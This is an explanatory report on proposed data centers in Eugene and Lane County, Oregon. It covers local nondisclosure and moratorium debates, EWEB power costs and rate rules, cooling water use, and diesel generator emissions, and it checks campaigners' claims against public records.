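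The order also may not last, because the manager can presumably withdraw it, whereas repealing an ordinance takes a public vote of the council. In November, Brock told the county's commissioners that a ban on these agreements "doesn't need to end in 2027" and should be permanent. He seems to have been referring to a temporary ban, most likely Eugene's.

Such bans could leave city staff knowing less about a coming project without telling the public any more. Companies ask for confidentiality partly because a landowner who learns that a large buyer is interested will raise the price, and partly to keep their plans from competitors. A company that cannot get a promise of confidentiality may tell the city less until it has bought the land. Still, a city that does not want data centers has little reason to accommodate these concerns, and one that does can change its policy openly.

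### Springfield and Lane County

Springfield responded a month later, at a council meeting on October 19. The city manager said that Springfield was not in data-center talks and does not use nondisclosure agreements (Schrock-Clevenger, 2026, *City manager says Springfield is not in data-center talks*). This should reassure residents about the present, but the statement only describes current practice. It would not stop the city from starting talks with a developer, whereas Eugene's order, though narrow, does forbid something.

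On November 3, Election Day, opponents took a petition to Lane County's commissioners. Brock said he and others had been circulating it for two weeks and had collected "well over 300 signatures." They asked the commissioners to:

- adopt an immediate moratorium on data centers and extend it to 240 days;
- prohibit public subsidies for large data centers;
- use zoning to ban the construction and operation of large data centers in the county;
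- ban nondisclosure agreements with companies interested in building them.

The first demand is for a 240-day pause, twice as long as Hillsboro's. If the commissioners had adopted it that day, it would have run until July 1, 2027, about when the Legislature usually finishes its odd-year session. Governor Kotek wants legislators to pass a statewide moratorium in that session, so the pause would roughly cover the wait. Brock did not give this as the reason for choosing 240 days, which is also two periods of 120 days.

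The county subsidy ban would change little while House Bill 4084 keeps new data centers out of the enterprise zone program. It would matter more once that exclusion ends, or if the county offered other incentives. Three weeks later, Brevig asked Eugene's council for a similar ban on public subsidies for companies trying to develop data centers.

The zoning demand is the most far-reaching because it covers operation as well as construction. A ban on operation could close a data center already in use, and its owner would be much more likely to sue than a developer who has not yet built anything. The petitioners may have meant to ban only the operation of new data centers. They would also need to define "large scale", since the county could hardly enforce the ban without a threshold.

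Sierra Barnett, who spoke at the same meeting, wanted the commissioners to go beyond existing zoning because "zoning laws can change." She told them they could change the zoning themselves, but they cannot do that for the Hynix plant because the property is inside Eugene. Barnett also credited the City Council with blocking the project, though the decision was Hunter's.

Her worry about zoning is reasonable, but it is an odd argument for a moratorium, which expires unless officials vote to extend it. A later council or board could repeal even a "permanent" ban. The petitioners were right to pair their request for a moratorium with a demand about zoning.

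Barnett said the "vast majority" of the county's citizens did not want a data center, and Brock said opponents were more than a small minority. The petition can't settle either claim, because its 300 signatures represent fewer than one in a thousand of Lane County's roughly 380,000 residents, and people who stop to sign a petition against something are not a random sample. It does show that a small group could collect hundreds of signatures in two weeks. Whole Community News broadcast two speakers from the meeting, both of whom opposed data centers, and included no reply from the commissioners.

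### Before the council's work session

Residents returned to Eugene's council on November 23. Brock told councilors to keep residents' views in mind "as you get ready for your work session on zoning for data centers." He also asked how EWEB could meet a large data center's demand without raising prices. Pardee called AI data centers "ugly forbidding places" and said the best data center the city could have was its public library, which she described as beautiful and open to everyone.

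Miguel Rivas said that neither Eugene nor Springfield seemed interested in developing data centers, but that residents would keep raising the subject because "currently there is no moratorium." He hoped councilors would leave their meeting with a decision they could post on social media "in big text."

At the same meeting, McEndree said that all residents had was "the temporary data center moratorium as well as zoning regulations." Rivas was right about Eugene. McEndree may have been thinking of Kotek's freeze on the use of state-owned land, an understandable confusion because people were calling many different measures moratoriums. But a resident who believes Eugene already has a pause might see less need to ask for one.

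By late November, the nondisclosure order was the only measure Eugene was known to have adopted since the September meeting. The city had no moratorium, no ban and no new zoning rule for data centers.

The speakers were presumably referring to the work session that the council has tentatively set for December 14, three months after the meeting that filled City Hall. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported the date in September. The delay may have frustrated campaigners, but the council faced no deadline because no application was pending.

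At a work session, councilors discuss a subject with city staff, and the public normally listens without speaking. Brevig seemed to have this in mind when she asked the council to weigh residents' comments "as if we were there in the room." At the session, councilors can tell staff to draft an ordinance, ask for more information, or leave the code as it is. Even if the council agreed with the campaigners on December 14, new zoning rules would still need a hearing, and the council would probably not adopt them until 2027.

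## What would a large data center do to Eugene's power supply and bills?

On November 23, Robert Brock asked how EWEB could supply a large data center without raising everyone's prices. That was a question for the utility's commissioners, who set those prices. The answer depends on where the extra electricity would come from and whether the data center would pay its full cost.

### Where Eugene gets its electricity

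EWEB gets about 80 percent of its energy from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers and from the region's only nuclear plant. The utility's new contract with Bonneville runs through 2044 and covers energy worth $2.5 billion to $3 billion, according to Orlowski's *EWEB signs new contract with BPA through 2044* (2025).

Federal law gives public utilities and cooperatives first claim on this power, at a price based on the Bonneville Power Administration's costs. The industry calls it "preference power," and it is cheap. Bonneville's *Preliminary FRP Surcharge Calculation* estimates an average rate of $39.24 per megawatt-hour, or just under 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, for the 2026 fiscal year.

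EWEB also generates power at its own dams, including the Carmen-Smith hydroelectric project on the upper McKenzie River. It buys power on the regional market when its supply runs short and sells when it has more than Eugene needs. Whole Community News (2024) reported that power purchases, mostly from Bonneville, take nearly 40 cents of every dollar the utility collects. Much of the rest presumably goes to things that cost about the same however much electricity people use, such as dams, substations, power lines and staff.

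Under its new federal contract, EWEB buys a block of power in amounts fixed in advance, though it can shift some of that power between hours. It can't simply draw more when a very large customer connects. Bonneville Power Administration's *2026 White Book* (2026) projects that the federal system would have an annual shortfall of 408 to 931 average megawatts under low-water conditions, but a surplus with median water. An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours.

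### What 100 megawatts would add

Data centers run day and night, but usually below full capacity. If a 100-megawatt center averaged 80 percent of its capacity, it would use 700,800 megawatt-hours a year (80 megawatts × 8,760 hours). In its 2026 budget, EWEB (2025) expected to sell about 2.4 million megawatt-hours to all its retail customers, so one hyperscale data center of this size would add about 29 percent to the utility's sales. The table applies the same 80 percent to other sizes, including the maximum loads that the Hynix plant's substation could carry now and with the two extra transformers that Colliers advertised.

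| Data center | Capacity (megawatts) | Yearly use (megawatt-hours) | Compared with EWEB's 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 25 | 175,200 | 7% |
| Hynix substation as it is | 84 | 589,000 | 25% |
| Hyperscale | 100 | 700,800 | 29% |
| Hynix substation, enlarged | 164 | 1,149,000 | 48% |

EWEB is not used to growth like this. It forecast that its 2026 sales would be about the same as the year before, and expected only 26,000 megawatt-hours from people switching to electric cars and heating. A 100-megawatt data center would use 27 times as much.

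A utility also has to meet demand at its peak. During one cold spell in Eugene, with lows around 20 degrees, demand reached 475 megawatts at 8 a.m., according to *Frigid weather drives highest energy demand of the winter so far* (Orlowski, 2025). A data center drawing its full 100 megawatts that morning would have increased demand by 21 percent. Power is scarce and expensive at such times, so the cost of serving a data center depends partly on whether it would agree to use less power for a few hours.

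The campaign's comparison of a conventional data center with 20,000 homes seems even more overstated when based on average use instead of capacity. At the 1.5 kilowatts per house that Beyond Toxics uses, a 25-megawatt center averaging 80 percent of capacity would use as much electricity as 13,300 homes. The number may be even lower for Eugene homes. EWEB equates 14,500 megawatt-hours with a year's electricity for about 750 average Eugene homes, or 2.2 kilowatts each, which would put the same data center at about 9,000 homes. EWEB's estimate of household use may be high, but many people in Eugene heat with electricity. The error adds little to the campaign's case, because 7 percent of the utility's sales is already a lot for one building.

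Brock also told the council that EWEB would have to fall back on natural gas and other fossil fuels, and pointed out that the utility already had a deal to buy winter power from the University of Oregon's backup gas generator. His concern has some support from elsewhere in the region. Two analyses, from the conservation group Columbia Riverkeeper and the think tank Sightline Institute, found that a growing number of Northwest utilities were building gas plants or buying gas power to serve data centers (described in Baumhardt, 2026). EWEB could instead sign contracts for wind, solar or geothermal power, but it would have to find a seller and a way to move the power to Eugene.

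### How one customer changes other people's bills

The effect on other customers' bills depends on the difference between what the data center pays and what it costs EWEB to serve it. If a center using 700,800 megawatt-hours a year paid $10 per megawatt-hour less than its cost, the shortfall would be about $7 million a year. If EWEB spread that evenly over its present sales, everyone else would pay 0.29 cents more per kilowatt-hour. A home drawing an average of 1.5 kilowatts would pay about $3.20 more a month. If the data center instead paid $10 per megawatt-hour more than its cost, the same home could save about $3.20 a month.

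The power itself is likely to be the largest cost. If, for example, EWEB paid $30 more per megawatt-hour for new power than it pays Bonneville, but charged the data center as if it were using the cheaper federal supply, the shortfall would be $21 million a year, or about $9.60 a month for that home. The main protection for households is therefore a rule that keeps the data center's power costs separate.

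The cost of grid upgrades is harder to assign. EWEB can bill a customer for a substation and lines that serve only that customer, and the Hynix site already has a substation. Regional transmission lines, most of which Bonneville owns, serve many utilities. When Bonneville proposed new ways of planning for large loads, EWEB objected in its *Comments on July 9-10 Grid Access Transformation Project Workshop* (2025) that it did not yet understand how the agency would divide the costs, and asked, "Why aren't we talking about cost allocation?" If Bonneville charged EWEB for a new line, EWEB would need a contract with the data center that let it pass on the charge.

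A large customer can also lower other people's bills by sharing costs that the utility has to pay anyway. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm E3 with Amazon data centers as case studies, makes this argument. The argument is sound but limited, and EWEB has plenty of costs to share. Its customers will likely see both water and electric rates rise by roughly 7 percent in 2027 as the utility plans for infrastructure projects (McDonald, 2026, *EWEB's 2027 budget includes rate increases as it plans for infrastructure projects*), and no hyperscale data center caused those increases. A hyperscale data center that paid $5 per megawatt-hour more than it cost to serve would contribute $3.5 million a year toward such projects, which would take about $1.60 a month off a typical bill.

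That benefit lasts only as long as the customer stays. Hynix ran its plant for about ten years, but substations and transmission lines last for decades. If a data center closed early, EWEB could resell the power it had bought for the site, perhaps at a loss, but it could not easily move a substation. Other customers would then have to pay any costs the data center had not covered.

Evidence from other places is mixed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a case in which the largest rate increases came with a fall in electricity use, the opposite of what one would expect if growth were the main cause. It reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found similar results everywhere except in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. E3 also describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found electricity rates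 rose slightly on average across a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived. None of these studies examined the effect of one customer adding 29 percent to a city utility's sales.

Portland General Electric (PGE), Oregon's largest electric company, is a closer example. Its bills have risen nearly 50 percent in five years, and the Citizens' Utility Board, a watchdog group, found that data centers were one of the causes. PGE spent $210 million because of their growth in a single year, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (2026). Legislators passed the POWER Act partly because of those costs.

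### What the POWER Act requires, and of whom

The POWER Act requires investor-owned utilities to put data centers and other users of more than 20 megawatts in a separate rate class. It applies to PGE, Pacific Power and Idaho Power, according to *POWER Act*, a fact sheet that supporters gave legislators. The sheet reports that PGE's household rates rose by 7.63 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2015 and 2024, while rates for large industrial users, the class that then included data centers, rose by 2.08 cents. This gap does not by itself prove that households subsidize large industrial users, because it costs more to deliver a kilowatt-hour to a house than to a factory with its own substation.

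The Oregon Public Utility Commission, which regulates these companies' prices, created the first such class on May 7, 2026. The class, called Schedule 96, covers PGE's large customers (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure To Protect Customers*, 2026). The commission heard the matter as a contested case, with three rounds of testimony and an evidentiary hearing. Amazon's data center company took part (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *Order No. 26-154*, 2026).

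Schedule 96 requires long contracts and makes data centers pay for upgrades to the local distribution network, according to Utility Dive. Developments Today's *Oregon is putting guardrails around hyperscale demand* gives the details:

- contracts last 10 to 30 years, depending on the project's size;
- the minimum demand charges for generation and transmission are 90 percent of the capacity a customer contracts for, whether or not it uses that much;
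- projects above 100 megawatts pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, which goes toward offsetting households' costs.

For a data center just above 100 megawatts and averaging 80 percent use, the extra cent would come to about $7 million a year.

PGE then planned to raise rates for its large-load customers by 29 percent, according to a June report, *Portland General Electric to increase data center rates by 29%* (Samayoa, 2026). Its residential rates fell by 1.3 percent, or about $1.91 a month for a typical customer (OPB, 2026). The saving is small compared with an increase of nearly 50 percent in five years. The law's larger benefit may be the future costs that households avoid, which will take years to measure.

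Pacific Power came next, with a September settlement under which it would assign the cost of new energy projects and infrastructure for data centers directly to their operators. The Citizens' Utility Board called the deal "the strongest from a for-profit electric utility yet" (The Corvallis Advocate, *Pacific Power and State Regulators Near Deal*, 2026). The state had approved new rules for the company by mid-November (Megaw, *Oregon Orders Data Centers to Pay Their Own Power Costs*, 2026).

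None of this binds EWEB, because chapter 757 of Oregon's statutes, which the commission uses to regulate investor-owned companies' rates, does not cover EWEB's. EWEB sets its rates under the city charter, using a cost-of-service study that divides the system's costs among classes of customers. Such a study can divide known costs fairly, but it offers less protection if a customer closes halfway through the life of its substation.

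### EWEB's own rules for very large customers

When Laura Allen raised her neighbors' worries in October, Commissioner John Brown told her that the board was "very, very cognizant about rates" and that EWEB is "consumer-owned, and so it's all of ours," Whole Community News reported.

The policy on very large loads that Brown mentioned appears in the February 2025 version of EWEB's *Customer Service Policy* (2025) as G-4, a price schedule for customers whose demand exceeds 10 megawatts. The schedule's strictest terms apply to a customer that Bonneville classifies as a "New Large Single Load."

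That classification dates from a 1980 law. Congress wanted to discourage large power users from moving to the Northwest for cheap federal electricity, so it told Bonneville to charge a different rate for serving them, based on the cost of new resources. A New Large Single Load is a new or expanded load that adds 10 average megawatts or more at a single facility within 12 months. The local utility can serve it with Bonneville power at the New Resources rate or with power from another source, according to Bonneville Power Administration's *New large single load* (2020). A load keeps the classification even if it later shrinks.

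The rule is still in force. Bonneville Power Administration's *2026 Power Rate Schedules and General Rate Schedule Provisions* list the New Resource rate separately from the ordinary rate for public utilities. Bonneville's *Provider of Choice Policy* (2024), written for the next round of contracts, also keeps new large single loads in a separate category.

At 80 average megawatts, a hyperscale data center would use eight times the limit. EWEB would then deny it preference power and calculate an individual price that included the cost of buying its electricity. The data center would also pay a facilities charge and the added cost of complying with Oregon's renewable energy standard. EWEB could adjust the price at any time if the power cost much more than forecast, or if the data center used much more or less than it had predicted. These terms answer most of Brock's question, since EWEB would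 buy more power and charge the data center for it.

The protection is weaker if the customer shuts down. The table compares EWEB's published terms for a New Large Single Load with PGE's under the POWER Act.

| | PGE, Schedule 96 | EWEB, Schedule G-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers the terms | More than 20 megawatts | Growth of 10 average megawatts in 12 months |
| Local grid upgrades | Customer pays for all distribution upgrades | Customer pays estimated cost of new service, plus a facilities charge |
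| Minimum bill | Demand charges on 90% of contracted capacity | Basic charge of less than $2,800 a month |
| Contract length | 10 to 30 years | None stated |
| Extra charge above 100 megawatts | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | None stated |

Under the published schedule, a data center that switched off its servers could owe EWEB less than $34,000 a year, apart from any continuing facilities charge. The utility charges an exit fee for equipment it can't reuse, but only when territory changes hands or a customer leaves for another power supplier, not when a company goes out of business. EWEB can demand a deposit, a bond or a letter of credit from a customer it considers a financial risk.

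EWEB could solve the problem through a contract, since Schedule G-4 allows it to serve new loads under "separate power service contracts." It could require 20 years of minimum payments, as PGE might, or cash up front. But the schedule doesn't require such terms or specify whether the commissioners would have to approve the contract in public. A rule requiring both such terms and approval in public would give Alejandro Garcia Iboa much of the protection from data centers' costs that he asked for in September.

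A data center could also avoid Bonneville's definition of a New Large Single Load by growing slowly. Growth counts only if it reaches 10 average megawatts within 12 months, so a conventional 25-megawatt center averaging 80 percent use could stay under the limit by filling up over three years. It would still pay G-4 prices once its demand passed 10 megawatts, but it would avoid EWEB's individual pricing and facilities charge, which apply only to New Large Single Loads. A 100-megawatt center would have to spread its growth over nine years to stay under the limit, which few AI companies would accept.

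Allen's request for "complete transparency" may be harder to meet than Brown's friendly answer suggested. EWEB's privacy policy, which also covers applicants, generally requires a customer's consent before the utility discloses specific information about them. Neighbors could request a data center's application or contract under Oregon's public records law, but they might not get the full document.

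EWEB can refuse service on reasonable grounds such as a lack of capacity, provided it does not discriminate. Presumably a transmission shortage would qualify but a dislike of AI would not, so residents who want to keep data centers out altogether still need the council to act.

### Will developers seek out public utilities?

Beyond Toxics predicts that developers will seek out public utilities for cheaper power and lighter regulation. There is a partial precedent in Grant County, Washington, where the public utility district owns two large dams on the Columbia River. ProPublica reports that data center companies came for the cheap electricity and that demand has since soared.

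Eugene can't offer the same deal as Grant County, which had its own large dams and surplus power to sell. EWEB depends on Bonneville for about 80 percent of its energy, and Bonneville's rule keeps preference power from large new users. A developer might still save money in Eugene by avoiding PGE's surcharge and minimum payments. The campaign's argument about regulation is stronger, because no state commission would review EWEB's terms.

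The locations of Oregon's data centers only partly support this prediction. A state data center committee heard in May that data centers account for much of the growth in Oregon's electricity demand, especially in the territories of investor-owned utilities and rural cooperatives (State of Oregon, *DCAC Facilitator Meeting Summary*, 2026). Cooperatives are owned by their customers and, like EWEB, are not covered by the POWER Act. Umatilla Electric Cooperative, in the part of eastern Oregon where Amazon has built heavily, has fewer customers than EWEB but sells more electricity, according to EWEB's *Power Supply and Transmission*. City-owned utilities have seen much less of this growth. Their sales to businesses fell slightly between 2014 and 2024, while those of cooperatives more than quadrupled.

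All of that happened before the POWER Act, so the act can't have caused it. In July 2025, ten months before the state approved PGE's new rate class, EWEB told Bonneville that it had already received "multiple inquiries about adding large loads," some of them for data centers. EWEB said many other utilities were getting similar inquiries. The campaign's inference is reasonable, but PGE's higher rates are only a few months old, and it is too early to tell whether they are leading developers to choose Eugene.

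### A quarter of Oregon's power, and the claim that demand will double

Brock told the council that Oregon's 111 data centers already use nearly a quarter of the state's power, which matches the 23 percent reported in *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (Buckley, 2026). That figure comes from *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026), a study by the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia with funding from the Lemelson Foundation. The researchers relied on government agencies, private statistical services and interviews, and did not independently check all of that information. A Harvard study found that only Virginia has more hyperscale data centers and more demand from them, according to *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one other state* (Nanguneri, 2026).

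Eugene has three smaller data centers, which have contributed little to that total. But a single 100-megawatt center would account for 23 percent of EWEB's sales, including its own purchases, so one project could raise data centers' share of the city's electricity sales to the state's level.

The claim that data centers will double Oregon's energy consumption in five years is much weaker. Data centers now use 23% of the state's electricity. To double the total on their own, they would have to add as much as the whole state uses now, which means growing to more than five times their present use by about 2031.

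Beyond Toxics cites a January 2026 Oregonian article with "A 9-gigawatt problem" in its headline. That figure matches a projection by E3 (2026) that the Northwest will be short by 9 gigawatts of effective capacity in 2030 and by 14 to 18 gigawatts in 2035. Nine gigawatts is about what all of Oregon uses on average, according to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026).

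The claim that Oregon's electricity use will double in five years may come from a misreading of those statements. E3's figure covers six states, and it measures missing supply rather than growth in consumption. Data centers are also only part of the reason the region needs new power. Population growth, economic development and the closing of coal plants account for much of the need, according to OPB, and E3 assumed only a modest expansion of data centers.

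The guide's warning about blackouts has better support. OPB reported that the region could struggle to keep heaters running in extreme cold, or cooling systems in heat waves, if utilities don't add enough supply. Eugene would share that risk even if it never approved a data center, because EWEB buys power in the same regional market as the utilities that serve Hillsboro and Boardman. New data centers in those cities can also raise the price EWEB pays for power on a cold morning.

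## What would it do to water, air and noise?

A data center's water use, exhaust and noise mostly affect its neighbors and the other customers of its water system, while a power shortage affects the whole region. Nobody has published a design for a data center at the Hynix plant, so the best evidence comes from data centers already running elsewhere. Their water use varies enormously, mostly because they cool their servers in different ways.

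### Evaporation, closed loops and outside air

In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat from the building and flows through a tower, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 80 percent of the water an operator takes in can evaporate, and that the operator can recirculate the rest three to ten times. Researchers at Oregon's public universities wrote the paper, which is a draft, for the governor's data center committee.

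Some data centers blow outside air through the server rooms and need water only on hot days. Others keep their cooling water in a closed loop of pipes and release the heat through fans or large refrigeration machines called chillers. A data center described as "closed loop" can still use a lot of water if the operator connects the sealed loop inside the building to an evaporative tower outside.

Cooling with less water usually takes more electricity. Google (2023) reported a "cooling overhead" of 6 percent at one water-cooled campus in The Dalles, Oregon, compared with an industry average of 57 percent. Some of that gap probably comes from newer equipment and better design. But if servers drew 80 megawatts, every ten percentage points of extra overhead would add 8 megawatts, which over a year would equal about 3 percent of the electricity EWEB sells.

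Evaporative cooling works best in dry air, and a speaker in *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 2* (Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee, 2026) said eastern Oregon suits it especially well. Eugene has cool, damp winters, so outside air could provide much of the cooling there for most of the year.

A data center's cooling design can change its water use about tenfold. Evaporating a gallon of water removes roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 100-megawatt data center in Eugene that averaged 80 percent of capacity and cooled only by evaporation would evaporate about 770,000 gallons a day and take in about 960,000. Meta cools its campus in Prineville, in central Oregon, mainly with outside air. Cochran and colleagues report that the campus consumed 70 million gallons in 2024 while using 1,728 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or about 40 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate,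 the Eugene center would consume about 78,000 gallons a day.

### Google's water use in The Dalles

The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River, has unusually good records of Google's water use, which the city fought for 13 months to keep secret. Google used 104 million gallons there in 2012 and 434.4 million in 2024, according to city data published in Ehrlich's *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (2026). In 2025 its use rose another 26 percent to nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40 percent of the city's total (OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026)).

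Sierra Barnett told Lane County's commissioners in November that a recent data center in The Dalles had "increased their water usage by over 50% just in one year." The records don't support this. Google's water use there rose by 13 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025, and the 2025 increase added only about 9 percent to the whole city's use. Barnett may have attributed several years of growth to one year. Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, according to WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, and its use rose by about 55 percent from 2021 to 2025.

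Google's figure for 2021 is lower, at almost 275 million gallons. The two figures can both be right if Google counted only the water that evaporated and the city counted all the water it delivered. Google's figure is 77 percent of the city's, which is close to the universities' estimate of how much can evaporate. A developer's forecast should include both the water delivered and the water evaporated, since the utility has to supply the larger amount.

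The Dalles was a difficult place to add a large water user. State regulators declared its groundwater area critical in 1959, and the city takes most of its water from the Dog River, a small stream that helps keep threatened fish cool downstream. The city now wants to triple the size of its reservoir. The mayor said in OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) that Google was "not a factor in this at all." That is hard to reconcile with Google's use of more than a third of the city's water, though growth elsewhere in the city may account for part of the plan.

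Google has paid for some of the water infrastructure it needs. It agreed to transfer about $28.5 million in infrastructure to the city, and *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon* (Townsend, 2025) describes a system that stores rainy-season water underground for dry months. But the city forecasts that residential water rates will rise 99 percent by 2036. That forecast doesn't separate Google's share from the cost of replacing old pipes and serving new homes.

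In Hillsboro, by contrast, where the weather is much more like Eugene's, data centers used about 111 million gallons of water in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the city's demand, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026). The city's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* explains that the water department estimated the total from the economic development staff's records because it has no separate customer class for data centers. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be a small part of the city's water use.

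### The Hynix permit and the McKenzie River

Kathy Ging told EWEB's commissioners in September that Hyundai, the chip plant's first owner, held a permit for up to 3 million gallons a day and always used less, according to Whole Community News. The City of Eugene's *Public Can Review Draft Hyundai Wastewater Discharge Permit* (1997) announced a draft wastewater permit for the plant, but such a permit limits what a factory puts into the sewer, not how much water it gets from EWEB. Both the 3-million-gallon figure and Ging's claim about actual use remain unconfirmed.

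A large allowance would not be surprising, because when Hyundai announced the plant in 1995, the City of Eugene expected it to be "a significant consumer of electricity and water." EWEB said at the time that it had more capacity than Hyundai needed, but neither statement shows how much EWEB could spare today. A data center would also need its own wastewater permit, because federal rules limit such permits to five years.

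EWEB takes all of Eugene's drinking water from the McKenzie River. Its *Second Water Treatment Plant Funding Request* calls Eugene the largest city in the Northwest with only one water source, and proposes a backup plant on the Willamette River that could treat 19 million gallons a day. The backup plant would presumably be smaller than the main one, so comparing data centers' water use with its capacity probably overstates their effect on the normal supply.

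| Water user | Gallons a day | Share of a 19-million-gallon plant |
|---|---|---|
| 100-megawatt center in Eugene, cooled as in Prineville (estimate) | 78,000 | 0.4% |
| Meta, Prineville, 2024 | 192,000 | 1% |
| All Hillsboro data centers on city water, 2025 | 304,000 | 1.6% |
| 100-megawatt center in Eugene, evaporation only (estimate) | 960,000 | 5% |
| Google, The Dalles, 2025 | 1.5 million | 8% |
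| All data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, 2023 | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Permit that Ging described | 3 million | 16% |

The two rows based on Prineville count only water that evaporated, so they are somewhat low. The Loudoun County figure comes from Beyond Toxics' testimony guide, which cites 900 million gallons for the year. That total covers one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, and it is less per day than the amount in the permit Ging described for a single chip factory.

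Some public estimates for one data center are much higher. Hatch (2026) told the governor's committee that a data center can use about 2 billion gallons a year, and Senator Wyden's office has cited up to 5 million gallons a day. Either amount is more than three times what all of Google's buildings in The Dalles used in 2025. These estimates describe the extreme end of the industry and are a poor basis for planning in Eugene.

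But yearly averages can hide heavy water use in summer. A center cooled with outside air might use nearly all its water in the hottest weeks, when rivers are low and gardeners are watering. If the center that averages 78,000 gallons a day used its whole year's supply in 60 days, it would need about 470,000 gallons a day during that period. Beyond Toxics warned that a data center would take water from homes and businesses because 99.9 percent of Lane County was in drought. The drought figure alone doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't measure how much water EWEB can draw from the McKenzie. A better test would compare the center's peak use with EWEB's spare capacity in August.

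EWEB could set a daily limit on summer water use in the service contract, require the customer to publish its monthly water use, and charge it for any new pipes or treatment capacity. The data center could also use recycled wastewater, but someone would have to pay for the extra treatment and a pipeline to the site.

### Water used to make the electricity

Generating power for data centers takes more water than cooling them, according to Hager's *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them* (2026). Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct use by US data centers at 17 billion to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate that generating their electricity used 211 billion gallons in 2023.

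These indirect totals are much less useful in the Northwest. Cochran and colleagues attribute 19 billion gallons to the electricity Meta used in Prineville. Elsewhere in the same draft, they give a regional average water consumption of 2.51 gallons per kilowatt-hour, which would make the total only 4.3 billion. Both methods can count water that evaporates from reservoirs behind dams. Most of that water would evaporate no matter who bought the power, and it would not come out of Eugene's drinking water. New gas plants would use additional water for cooling, while new wind and solar farms would use almost none.

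### What goes into the sewer

If 80 percent of the water evaporates, the dissolved material it leaves behind becomes about five times as concentrated in the remainder. That is a serious concern where the supply already contains nitrates, as groundwater does around Boardman and Hermiston, and probably a smaller one with McKenzie water. Operators also add chemicals to prevent corrosion and scale. Some of these could kill the bacteria that a sewage plant uses to break down waste, and the plant can take several weeks to recover.

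Beyond Toxics also says the discharge can contain elevated levels of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that some cooling systems use. Cochran and colleagues found little specific information about what data centers discharge. The claim could therefore be right for some designs, but nobody knows how common the problem is. Staff at the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) told them that heat and trace metals matter most for fish and human health.

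Kucinski (2026) explained to the governor's committee that the state offers several permits for cooling water that a company releases onto land or into a river. In Eugene the water would more likely go to the city sewer. An older City of Eugene document sets the threshold for an industrial discharge permit at an average of 25,000 gallons a day, and the 100-megawatt center that relied on evaporation would send about 190,000 gallons. The city could use that permit to require a list of chemicals, temperature limits and regular sampling. It set a good precedent in 1997, when it sent Hyundai's draft permit to reviewers from places that already regulated similar factories, including Austin and San Jose, and from Corvallis, which is downstream (City of Eugene, *Wastewater Discharge Permit*, 1997).

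### When the generators run

When the power fails, batteries keep the servers going for about ten minutes while diesel generators start. Oregon's data centers have 2,482 large generators with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts, according to *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026), a presentation by a DEQ air quality manager. Operators typically test each one for half an hour every two weeks and run a longer test once a year. Amazon says its generators run for about 12 hours a year in all.

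Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine soot that can enter the bloodstream. There is strong evidence that it contributes to asthma, heart disease and cancer, but it is uncertain how much of it a data center's neighbors would breathe. *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that state regulators said routine generator testing does not release a concerning amount, but that they worry about long outages.

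Oregon's permits mainly cover generator testing. They limit non-emergency use to 100 hours a year, and often less. DEQ does not regulate emergency use at these sites, except that a data center's total emissions must stay below 100 tons a year of the main pollutants. Newer sites must also show that they meet air quality standards and go through a state review of toxic emissions. Neither federal nor state rules require filters or other exhaust controls on emergency generators, because operators rarely use them. In Lane County, the Lane Regional Air Protection Agency issues air permits instead of DEQ.

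### What OPB estimated for eastern Oregon

OPB calculated that if all 14 of Amazon's large data centers around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla lost power at once, they would emit about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is as much as 38,000 semi-trucks emit, and about twice as much as all the vehicles on Oregon's roads.

*How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes how OPB estimated those emissions. OPB listed every generator in the state permits and removed the cleaner ones, known as Tier 4. Two outside groups then estimated how many of the rest would run and how hard, and OPB published the low end of the range. Amazon did not challenge the final arithmetic, but it objected to the scenario of a power outage across its local utility's whole territory, because that had not happened in the utility's 89 years. Two weeks later, a wildfire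 cut power to a neighboring utility's entire territory for about an hour.

Beyond Toxics restates the finding as more nitrogen oxides than "all of Oregon's transportation systems combined," but OPB compared the generators only with road vehicles, and only over the same hour. The group's testimony guide also says that diesel generator "use" tripled nationally in five years. OPB reported that generator capacity at data centers nearly tripled between 2018 and 2024, which is little indication of how often the generators ran.

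Amazon's objection matters less in Eugene, because a single data center could run all its generators at once if it lost its own power supply, even without a regional blackout. The 14 sites have about 3,700 megawatts of generators, so OPB's estimate is roughly 5 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour per megawatt. At that rate, a site with 100 megawatts of generators would emit about a quarter of a ton an hour, as much as 1,000 semi-trucks. The real figure could be higher, because the 3,700 megawatts appears to include the cleaner generators that OPB left out of its emissions estimate.

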